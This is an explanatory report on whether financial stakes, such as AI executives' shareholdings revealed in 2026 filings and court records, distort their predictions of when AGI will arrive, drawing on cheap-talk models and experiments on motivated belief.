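# Do financial stakes distort AI leaders' predictions of when AGI will arrive?

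## What the incentive explanation claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when, or whether, it will arrive. Some of the earliest predicted dates come from people who run AI companies. Many of them own shares that rise in value, or need funding that is easier to raise, when others expect AGI soon. The incentive explanation is the claim that AI leaders predict that AGI will arrive soon because they gain financially when others believe them.

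An exchange from March 2025 shows the usual form of the dispute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Anthropic was then a private company that relied on investors to fund its research. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported the prediction and remarked that such claims help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy supplies. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that businesses have made big investments, "and they have to pay off".

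Kersting was speaking of AI companies in general. He also told Barfield that human intelligence is so outstanding that computers will take a long time to match it, if they ever do. Unlike his remark about investments, which concerns why companies make the forecast, this argument concerns whether the forecast is true and doesn't depend on anyone's financial stake in AI.

### Forecasts and shares

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive. The most useful timelines give probabilities by date, for example a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2060. The year at the 50% mark is the forecaster's median. In this example, the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by 2036 as it is to arrive later or never. A group's median forecast is usually the middle value of its members' medians. "As early as 2026" gives only the early end of a range, and a person could say it with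 a median of 2027 or 2040.

Speakers also mean different things by AGI. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no one-sentence definition. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes both and concludes that definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever claims to be building AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) compares two statements that use the term differently. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expected AGI "within the next couple years", by which he meant an uneven system that could still do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI already existed. His test was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth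 a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A speaker with a stake can therefore make AGI seem closer by naming an earlier year or by choosing an easier test.

Equity is part-ownership of a company, held as shares. A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by the price of one share. Young companies often pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in stages as they stay in the job, commonly over four years.

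Example:

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed that day at $97.17, according to BusinessToday's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. The closing price valued the company at about $1.8 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. An employee's 10,000 shares would have been worth $830,000 at the offer price and $971,700 at the close. If half of those shares had not yet vested, about $486,000 of the closing value would have depended on her staying and on what investors thought of the company in later years.

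Financial exposure is how much a person's wealth or an organisation's funding would change if belief in near-term AGI rose or fell. A junior engineer paid largely in unvested shares may have more exposure than a billionaire whose money is in farmland.

### Three separate claims

People who offer the incentive explanation often run three claims together:

- the pattern: people with more financial exposure predict earlier dates than people with less;
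- the cause: the exposure makes their dates earlier than they would otherwise be;
- the error: their dates are too early, and AGI will come later or not at all.

People with a financial stake in AI could predict earlier AGI than people without one even if the stake had no effect on their predictions. For example, an engineer who owns shares in an AI company might expect AGI in 2030, while a professor who owns none expects it in 2045. If the engineer already expected 2030 as a student and took her job for that reason, her shares didn't cause her earlier prediction.

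Suppose instead that she would have said 2040 without the shares, that owning them moved her forecast to 2030, and that AGI then arrives in 2030. The cause would be present without the error, because her forecast would be biased but correct. The cause can also be present without the pattern. If the shares moved her forecast from 2060 to 2045, she and the professor would give the same year, and comparing their forecasts would not reveal the bias. Finally, if neither of them owned anything, both said 2030, and 2030 passed without AGI, they would have made the error without having a stake.

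Each claim needs its own evidence. Dated forecasts, sorted by the forecasters' financial holdings, can show whether predictions vary with financial stakes. Showing that the stakes cause the pattern is harder, because it requires some idea of what the same people would have predicted with nothing to gain. Only technical argument, or the passing of the predicted date, can settle whether the forecasts are wrong. Hanna and Bender's complaint about definitions matters here, because a forecast of something nobody has defined cannot turn out to be false. A critic who holds that AGI means nothing in particular therefore cannot consistently claim that predictions of it are false.

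### What a motive can show

Concluding that a statement is false because the speaker profits from it is a fallacy, a form of ad hominem argument. Many vaccines work even though their makers profit from saying so. Likewise, whether AGI arrives by 2030 depends on algorithms, chips, data and electricity, not on Amodei's shareholding.

It is reasonable to trust a statement less when the speaker profits from it, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, which is odds of 1 to 4. An adviser with nothing to gain then tells her that it will. If such an adviser would say this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the statement is four times as likely if it is true than if it is false. She therefore multiplies her odds by four, which gives even odds, or 50%.

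Now she hears the same sentence from an executive who is raising money. He would say it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Her odds grow by a factor of 0.95/0.90, about 1.06, so her estimate rises from 20% to 21%. She discounts his testimony almost completely, but her estimate doesn't fall below 20%. To go lower, she would need a speaker who is more likely to predict AGI when it is far away than when it is near, or a separate reason to think it is far away.

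Remarks against interest deserve attention, as the same figures show. Suppose the executive said that AGI was more than five years off. He would say this 5% of the time if AGI were near and 10% of the time if it were not, so hearing it would halve her odds and lower her estimate to 11%, a much larger change than his usual message can produce.

The discount applies to a person's word, but not in the same way to reasons that others can check. If the executive publishes test results and a trend line, the listener can examine the tests, ask which ones he left out, and extend the line herself.

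### How the accusation developed

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had worked on AI safety, argued in a post titled "The AI Timelines Scam" that active pressures were distorting opinion towards short timelines. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity, the point at which AI progress escapes human control, within ten years. She took this as a sign that the effect reached well beyond a small circle. Taylor also doubted the technical arguments for near-term AGI, and wrote that she would have published a very different post, or none, if she had thought they had merit.

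Her readers raised several objections that recur in most later versions of the debate. One commenter agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, for roughly Taylor's reasons, but said that most of the advocates of short timelines he knew worked in nonprofits, and that many of those she criticised were professors. If people without shares commonly held the belief, shares could not be its main source. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities have incentives of their own, because they sell advice, which is worth more when a technology looks both promising and dangerous. A third said that researchers faced pressure to give long timelines, because that was the respectable view and because those who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, feared for the field's credibility.

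The word "scam" also caused a dispute, because it suggests a strategic statement, a public forecast that differs from what the speaker believes and is made to influence listeners. The commenter who had mentioned nonprofits thought that Taylor's evidence showed at most motivated belief, a sincere belief biased towards what benefits the believer, and that it was unfair to call this a lie. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff's fund was a pyramid scheme regardless of what Madoff admitted to himself. Her answer is reasonable for an investor deciding whether to rely on a forecast, but less helpful for judging whether a particular executive is honest.

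The strongest objection was about method. The same commenter said that one could write an equally persuasive essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines, and that evidence which would turn up whether or not a claim is true does not support it. Taylor denied that she could have written the opposite essay without lying, and compared her post to one side's case in court. With that comparison she partly conceded the point, since a court hears the other side before it decides. A list of pressures towards early dates is evidence of a net bias only once someone has also listed the pressures towards late dates and weighed the two.

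Six years later, one participant returned to the discussion to say that she had badly underestimated AI's practical importance. She wrote that the boosters of 2019, "whatever their incentives", had been right about the direction, though AGI may have been the wrong name for what was coming. Her remark does not settle whether money had influenced their forecasts.

By 2025, critics had shifted the accusation from the field in general to named chief executives. One article that argued for AGI by 2030 opened with the views of company heads. In an online discussion of it, a reader objected that nobody takes tobacco executives seriously on the safety of tobacco, or cryptocurrency executives on the future of cryptocurrency. The article's author replied that these forecasts are about what a product will be able to do, and that one might sensibly ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years.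 The reader said he would not trust car executives either, but would listen to their technicians, preferably off the record.

The two comparisons in that objection are less similar than they seem. Tobacco companies knew things about their product that the public didn't, and hid them. A cryptocurrency executive may know little more than his customers, but his forecast can raise the price of what he owns just because people believe it. AI executives resemble both because they see systems before the public does, and their companies are worth more when the public expects a great deal from AI.

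Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, directed the complaint at the press. In *Promises are cheap*, published early in 2026, he discussed predictions that the head of Microsoft's AI division had given to the Financial Times. He argued that executives have learned they can make promises without consequences, and that newspapers print forecasts from people who "stand to gain immensely" with too little scepticism. He wanted coverage to include the speaker's conflicts of interest, the speaker's earlier predictions and an independent opinion. These are ways to discount a source, and a reader who expects AGI next year could support all of them. To argue that the predictions are wrong, he used other evidence, such as a database of lawyers caught relying on material that AI had invented, which had grown from 112 cases to 914 in under a year. In *Sorry, Sam and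 Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, published in July 2026, he returned to what he calls "CEO said a thing" journalism and wrote that outlandish claims are practically part of the job.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus also blames "doomers", people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. In his view, they are nominally independent of the AI companies and have given them free publicity by announcing that AGI is close. If he is right, some people spread the forecast for reasons other than company equity.

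In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, critics extended the charge from forecasts to warnings. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, the investor Michael Burry called this "self-serving" because a slowdown would hold back competitors, and because a company that calls its product a threat to humanity also implies that the product is very powerful. The article treats this as an allegation and points out that Anthropic has warned of catastrophe for years. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, wrote that month that predictions of disaster impress potential investors. Both may be correct about who benefits, but if promises, warnings and calls for delay all count as salesmanship, none of them can serve as evidence for the incentive explanation, because no statement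 by an executive would count against it.

*Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge on the day Anthropic's shares went on sale, argues instead that the company's employees believe their own forecasts, citing reporting that they shrugged off their new fortunes. If that indifference is real, it would be evidence against strategic statements, but it would not rule out motivated belief, which is sincere by definition. The article also acknowledges that the employees may be wrong.

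### Rival explanations

Other explanations can produce the same pattern without any effect of money on belief:

- Selection: Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work for the companies developing them.
- Inside information: company leaders know of unreleased models and research that outsiders lack, and this knowledge may justify an earlier date.
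- Belief that came before the stake: a founder may have expected AGI soon while owning nothing, and started the company because of it.

All of these can be true of one person, and of a person whose shares have also affected his judgement.

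## Financial records: who gains if people expect AGI soon

Testing whether people with more at stake predict earlier dates requires knowing what each of them owns. Much of this was private until 2026, when SpaceX and Anthropic filed documents to sell shares to the public, and the holdings of OpenAI's leaders were revealed in court during a lawsuit over the company.

### Anthropic's founders

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the founders' holdings from that filing. On 30 September each of the seven held between 232 million and 244 million shares, counting options and stock units due within 60 days. Dario Amodei had about 240.6 million. His shares were worth $14.2 billion at $58.90,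 the price investors paid in a private round that spring. They were worth about $20 billion at November's offer price of $83, and about $23.4 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading.

Press reports give two different percentages for the Anthropic founders' holdings. ABC Audio, in a report that WOKV carried, put each founder at 3.6% to 3.7% of the voting common shares. Lichtenberg estimated that Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares of all kinds, including promised ones. By that count, each founder owned about 1.4% of the company, which is the better measure of financial exposure. The founders would have much more control than either percentage under a plan described in Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*, which would give a company they control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

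ABC also reported that each founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares at the listing. At Anthropic's initial price range of $70 to $78 a share, each would keep a stake worth more than $17 billion.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have all pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, although The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* notes that the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who kept the pledge would cut their personal stake from, for example, $20 billion to $4 billion, but might still care a great deal about how much money their chosen causes received.

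The seven founders have almost equal stakes, so the stakes cannot explain differences in their AGI predictions. If Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, who own about 242 million shares each, gave dates ten years apart, something other than the size of their stakes would have to explain the gap.

### Elon Musk

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, on 2 February 2026 and listed its own shares on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In May Musk owned about 5.1 billion SpaceX shares and options on roughly 350 million more, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trillionaire Milestone Is Step Closer With SpaceX Filing* (2026). On 19 November the shares were trading near their initial price of $135, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic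 in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If Musk still had all 5.1 billion shares, they were worth about $690 billion.

Much of that value has little to do with AGI. Starlink, the satellite internet service, brought in nearly 70% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, while the AI business lost $6.4 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. But if a tenth of the value of Musk's holding depended on near-term AGI, that tenth would be worth $69 billion, more than three times an Anthropic founder's entire stake.

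Musk also earns money from a competitor, Anthropic, which pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Even if xAI fell behind, he would gain from investors funding Anthropic.

### Sam Altman and OpenAI

Altman runs OpenAI but reportedly owns no shares in it directly. The record from 2026 supports this, but it also shows that he has large investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

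Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, seeking $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. On 12 May his lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with values as of 31 December 2025. The largest, as set out in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), were:

- $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant;
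- $633 million in Stripe, a financial software company;
- $258 million in Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing company.

Together these come to about $2.6 billion. Altman had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025, although NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* still listed Reddit among his investments months after the trial. The judge later accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*), but this does not change what Altman owned.

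In an interview published on 5 October 2026, Altman told Vanity Fair that he had no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment with the start-up fund Y Combinator. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* that he called turning down shares a mistake, because people distrusted him for it. At a later New York Times event, he said he "should have listened to Greg" Brockman, who had urged him to take equity.

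Of Altman's investments, the fusion company Helion is the most closely tied to expectations about AI. Helion has no revenue, and in 2024 it agreed to secure future energy for OpenAI. Altman testified that he had recused himself from that deal on both sides. Investors who expect AI to need enormous amounts of electricity have a reason to pay more for a fusion company, so Altman can gain from optimism about AI. He would gain more directly if he owned OpenAI shares, because Helion's value also depends on whether it can make fusion work.

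OpenAI has far more at stake financially than Altman does. The Los Angeles Times' *How the coming AI-related IPOs could puncture the AI bubble* cites figures, which OpenAI did not confirm, showing that the company lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion. A company losing that much needs investors to believe in its future. Altman may also have motives that a list of shareholdings doesn't show. When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he answered that this "would be closer to true".

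Brockman testified in May that his OpenAI stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). He and Altman work at the same company and can see the same unreleased models, so inside information probably explains little of any difference between their forecasts. Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, so if he predicts AGI as early as Brockman does, direct ownership cannot explain his forecast.

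A nonprofit can have a financial stake too. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

### Alphabet, Nvidia and Microsoft

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The value of any Alphabet shares he owns depends on advertising and cloud computing as well as on AI. A shift in expectations about AGI would therefore probably change his wealth by a smaller percentage than an Anthropic founder's.

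Alphabet also profits when Anthropic does well. Mint reported that Google and Amazon would each own more than 5% of Anthropic after its listing. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each stake would be worth over $75 billion. Anyone at Google DeepMind who owns Alphabet shares therefore has a small indirect stake in a rival lab.

Nvidia and Microsoft both sell to AI companies and invest in them. Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately, alongside its public sale, to buyers including both companies, WGCU reported. Nvidia's shares rose nearly 3% on the day Anthropic published its S-1, according to The Free Press Journal.

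Nvidia's exposure differs from that of a company trying to build AGI, because Nvidia earns money when customers buy chips, whether or not the chips ever produce AGI. It still benefits when customers believe AGI is near, because they buy more chips and buy them sooner. If AGI never came but businesses kept finding uses for ordinary AI, Nvidia could still do very well.

### How much of Anthropic's price depends on AGI

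A large shareholder has a reason to encourage people to believe AGI will arrive soon only if the share price depends on that belief. Anthropic is the easiest company to examine, because it has published its accounts and most of its business is AI.

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. At that rate Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, so investors paid roughly 22 times annualised revenue. They paid 43 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, which was about $35 billion.

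Fast growth could justify a valuation of 22 times revenue, so the multiple isn't necessarily a bet on AGI. Suppose Anthropic eventually keeps 30% of its revenue as profit and investors value it at 20 times profit. It would then be worth six times its revenue. For investors to earn 15% a year, the company's $1.5 trillion value would have to reach about $3 trillion in five years. That would require annual revenue of about $500 billion, or growth of about 50% a year. If Anthropic kept only 15% of its revenue as profit, it would need about $1 trillion in revenue, or growth of about 72% a year.

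Recent growth has been much faster. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. Most of the revenue came from businesses that paid by usage, for work such as coding and research. The systems they used fall short of AGI as this report defines it.

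AI companies also appear to have room to earn more. In its prospectus, Anthropic in effect put its market at $40 trillion, the estimated value of all the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Revenue of $500 billion would be 1.25% of that. An AI tool that made office workers moderately faster might earn that much without replacing them, but a company would need something much closer to AGI to earn a large part of the $40 trillion.

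The case against relying on ordinary growth is that it may not last. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was up 45% on the previous quarter, which the newsletter writer thezvi considered a slowdown. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so losing one would hurt the company. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told NPR that it was unclear how quickly businesses would adopt AI. Radios spread from 10% of American homes to 90% within a decade, he said, while washing machines took several decades. Gary Marcus, whom thezvi quotes, saw no "chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet growth projections circulating at the time. Thezvi called the same projections modest in many ways and said he would bet on them at suitable odds.

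A Los Angeles Times columnist was more critical in June 2026, arguing that founders take their companies public when enthusiasm is high so that they can sell at a good price. He also said that AI companies were relying on vague promises of higher productivity, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet reported a profitable quarter. Anthropic has since reported a small operating profit for the second quarter, which weakens that part of his argument. His point about timing still matters, because a founder about to sell shares has an unusually direct interest in what buyers believe at the time.

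Anthropic's share price rose 41% between the spring round and the November listing, from $58.90 to $83. Its quarterly revenue rose by a similar amount, 45%, between the second quarter and the third. This is weak evidence that investors were pricing Anthropic largely on its sales, because two prices are too few to establish it and fast-growing sales are one reason people expect AGI soon.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Investors are therefore probably paying partly for the chance of AGI, but the company's accounts don't show how much.

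### What a later date would cost a shareholder

Investors pay less today for money that will arrive later. The discount rate is the annual return they require for waiting. At a rate *r*, a payoff *P* that arrives in *t* years is worth *P* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today.

Example:

At a discount rate of 15%, a $100 payoff is worth about $66 today if it arrives in three years and about $25 if it arrives in ten, a drop of about 62%.

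An Anthropic founder whose shares are worth $17 billion would lose about $5.3 billion if investors decided that AGI was ten years away instead of three. This assumes that half of the shares' value, $8.5 billion, comes from profits that investors expect when AGI arrives, and that the other half comes from business Anthropic would do anyway.

The assumption that half of the stake depends on AGI is illustrative. If only a tenth did, the loss would be about $1.1 billion. The loss also depends on the discount rate. At 8%, with half of the stake depending on AGI, the same delay would cost about $3.5 billion.

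An interview is unlikely to change investors' expected date for AGI by seven years, so a smaller change is more realistic. Under the original assumptions, bringing the date forward by one month would add about $100 million to the founder's stake. It would add nearly as much to the stakes of the other six founders, even if they had said nothing. Founders can therefore profit from early forecasts made by others, and a founder who makes one receives only a small part of the total gain.

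The calculation also assumes that shareholders will receive the payoff. Mowshowitz jokes grimly that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Someone who fears that outcome has less reason to want AGI soon, but he could still gain if other people expect it soon, because he can sell shares before it arrives.

### The contract that once depended on AGI

Microsoft once had a financial reason to want AGI late. Under its agreement with OpenAI, reaching AGI would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the wording through several versions:

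- July 2019: OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.
- 2023: A new agreement defined AGI by money. OpenAI would reach it when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information reported this in December 2024.
- October 2025: If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first.
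- February 2026: The two companies stated that the definition and the process had not changed.

Under the latest terms, dated 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause had been dropped, and The Decoder also reported this. Quartz (2026) explained that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what it is owed.

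The old clause gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposing interests over declaring that AGI had arrived, but not over forecasting it. A Microsoft executive could predict AGI within two years without the company losing any rights, and the prediction might even raise the value of its OpenAI shares. The 2023 definition reduced the conflict further, because a system able to generate $100 billion in profit would have benefited Microsoft greatly as an investor.

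The clause therefore deserves modest weight as a reason for Microsoft to favour late dates, and only for statements made before 27 April 2026. Since then, Microsoft has profited mainly as a major OpenAI shareholder, according to The Decoder, so its interests now look much more like those of OpenAI's other investors.

### Money on the sceptics' side

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. It works on "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. LeCun argues that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not lead to human-level intelligence. Investors who agree with him have more reason to fund his company.

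His stake gives him a reason to criticise a rival method, but not to predict late AGI. His company would become more valuable if investors believed that world models would produce AGI within five years. He gains most by convincing people that the leading companies are using the wrong method and that his own will produce AGI soon.

Other critics can earn money from books, paid newsletters and talks, and may lose readers if they change their minds. Short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall, gain directly when others lose faith in AI. A critic's earnings are usually tiny beside $17 billion, but a larger sum doesn't necessarily put more pressure on a person. A writer who could lose most of his income may feel more pressure than a billionaire who could lose a third of a fortune he will never spend. Altman told Vanity Fair that there was no more "stuff" he wanted.

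Some news outlets also have ties to the AI companies they cover. NPR disclosed in its report on the listing that Anthropic supports it financially, and Vanity Fair disclosed that its parent company has a content deal with OpenAI.

### Regulation as a cost of early dates

A public that expects AGI soon may demand strict rules for the companies building it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about closer scrutiny and political backlash, WGCU reported. Technology shares fell after the US elections of November 2026 because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. The fall suggests that investors expect regulation to cost the industry money, but forecasts of AGI may have had little to do with it, since voters' complaints about data centres had been prominent in the campaign.

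In the earlier example, belief that AGI was three years away instead of ten was worth $5.3 billion to the founder. Suppose strict rules would halve his $17 billion stake, a loss of $8.5 billion. To cancel the gain, that belief would have to make strict rules about 62 percentage points more likely, which seems a lot. If only a tenth of his stake depended on AGI, an increase of about 12 points would be enough.

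Fear of regulation could therefore outweigh the gain from predicting that AGI will arrive soon if investors value a company mainly for its present sales, but this is much less likely if its valuation depends largely on AGI. The fear also depends on which rules a founder expects. Michael Burry criticized Amodei on the grounds that a slowdown would hold back competitors, and a founder who expected rules with that effect would have little reason to fear them.

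## Theory: how a stake could change a forecast

An Anthropic founder gains when investors expect AGI soon, but that gain may not affect the date he gives. People with large stakes could predict earlier dates than other people for any of five reasons. Two involve money changing the forecast, either through strategic statements that the leader doesn't believe or through motivated belief, which is sincere. The other three are selection, a belief that came before the stake, and inside information. In those cases, a leader would give the same date even if he had to give up all his shares tomorrow.

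### Strategic statements

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't check it. An executive's remark that AGI is three years away comes close to this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of such talk. In the model, a sender knows a fact that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver responds with an action that affects them both. The receiver knows that their interests overlap but are not identical.

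Suppose a leader privately knows how many years away AGI is. An investor knows only that the number lies between 0 and 40, and considers every number in that range equally likely. The investor wants an accurate belief, but the leader wants her to believe a number five years lower than the true one. If she took him literally, he would subtract five from every answer. Once she learned to add five back, he would subtract ten, and so on. Exact numbers therefore can't carry information between them.

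Rough statements can still be credible when the speaker has a stake in how the listener responds. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither the speaker nor the listener would gain by behaving differently, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Example:

The leader says "soon" if AGI is less than 30 years away and "far off" if it is 30 to 40 years away. The investor knows this, so she expects AGI in 15 years if he says "soon" and in 35 years if he says "far off", the midpoints of the two ranges.

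If the true number is 31, he wants her to believe 26. That is closer to 35 than to 15, so he has no reason to lie. If it is 29, he wants her to believe 24, which is closer to 15, so he says "soon". If it is exactly 30, he doesn't mind which he says.

The number of useful statements depends on how far he wants to mislead her:

- by one year: four statements, covering 0–16, 16–28, 28–36 and 36–40 years;
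- by five years: two statements, covering 0–30 and 30–40 years;
- by ten years or more: none, so she ignores him and keeps her original estimate of 20 years.

(These figures come from the simplest version of the model, in which each side wants her belief to be as close as possible to its own target. The 1982 proof contained some mistakes, but Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected them and confirmed the theorem.)

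Whenever the forecaster can inform his listener, the earliest range of dates is the widest. "Soon" is therefore his vaguest forecast, and she learns much more when he says AGI is far off.

The investor in this model isn't fooled on average, because she knows the executive's motive and allows for it. But she loses information, which leaves them both worse off. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the sender learns the fact, both sides expect to do best when his messages divide the possibilities into as many ranges as possible. If investors routinely discount a chief executive's forecasts, he will struggle to convince them when his company makes a real breakthrough. Strategic statements shift beliefs in the direction he wants mainly among people who underestimate his motive, such as a newspaper reader who doesn't know that he is raising money.

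AI leaders face conditions that the model leaves out. They speak to investors, recruits and regulators at the same time, and these groups may react to an early date in opposite ways. People can also hold their old predictions against them, and some false statements have worse consequences than others. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel to the model, in which misreporting carries a penalty. A securities filing is roughly like this second channel, and a podcast is roughly like the first. An executive who wrongly promises AGI on a podcast risks embarrassment, but a false statement to investors in an S-1 can lead to a lawsuit. If his public forecasts are strategic, he should be bolder on the podcast than in the filing.

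Other models assume that a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because listeners can verify whatever he reveals. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to work published in 1981. These models suit a company that publishes test results outsiders can reproduce. Listeners can trust those results, but the company may have left out other tests.

### Motivated belief

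A leader who says exactly what he thinks can still be biased. The best-known experiments on this kind of bias come from Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, and their colleagues. They used lawsuits to study whether having something to gain changes a person's honest prediction.

The researchers gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of evidence about a real collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly assigned one student to play the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other to play the driver. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file. They rewarded accurate guesses, so a student gained nothing by exaggerating. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

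*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the results of the first version, which the researchers ran with 160 students and published in 1993. Students playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $14,527 higher, on average, than students playing the driver. The judge awarded $30,560, so the gap was nearly half of the actual award. The two groups differed by even more, $17,709, on what settlement would be fair.

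*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a remedy in a later version of the experiment, with 98 business students. The researchers asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before making a prediction. Among these pairs, the average gap between the two predictions was $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. Among the other pairs, the average gap was $21,783, and 35% failed to settle.

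Warning people about the bias didn't work. Babcock and colleagues reported that students who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So an AI executive who says he knows about his conflict of interest has not shown that he has corrected for it. A written list of his best reasons for thinking AGI will arrive late would be more reassuring.

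*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this research, concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Students in the 1993 experiment remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other, and expected a judge to find their own arguments stronger. Similarly, a leader who reads one study showing rapid progress and another showing persistent failures could remember both, give more weight to the first, and sincerely predict an early date.

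#### Does it take money?

Much of the research on lawyers suggests that a role is enough to bias a prediction. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a mock Supreme Court case. The instructor assigned the roles at random, and most students had 40 minutes or less to read the case and argue it. In an anonymous survey afterwards, over 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who had argued against it. The share among students who had played the judge was in between. A reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

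Lawyers often choose their clients, so a lawyer's confidence in a case may be the reason she took it. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, largely avoided this problem by studying student competitions at four law schools. According to Spamann, they believed three of the four schools assigned sides effectively at random. Students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had been given. Their writing instructors tended to rate the more overconfident students as worse advocates, so believing in a case doesn't necessarily make someone better at arguing it.

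These findings complicate any comparison based on shareholdings. Sam Altman owns no direct shares in OpenAI, but he has spent years arguing in its favor. If arguing for a company is enough to bias a person's beliefs, executives without shares will be biased too, and comparing them with executives who own shares will understate the bias.

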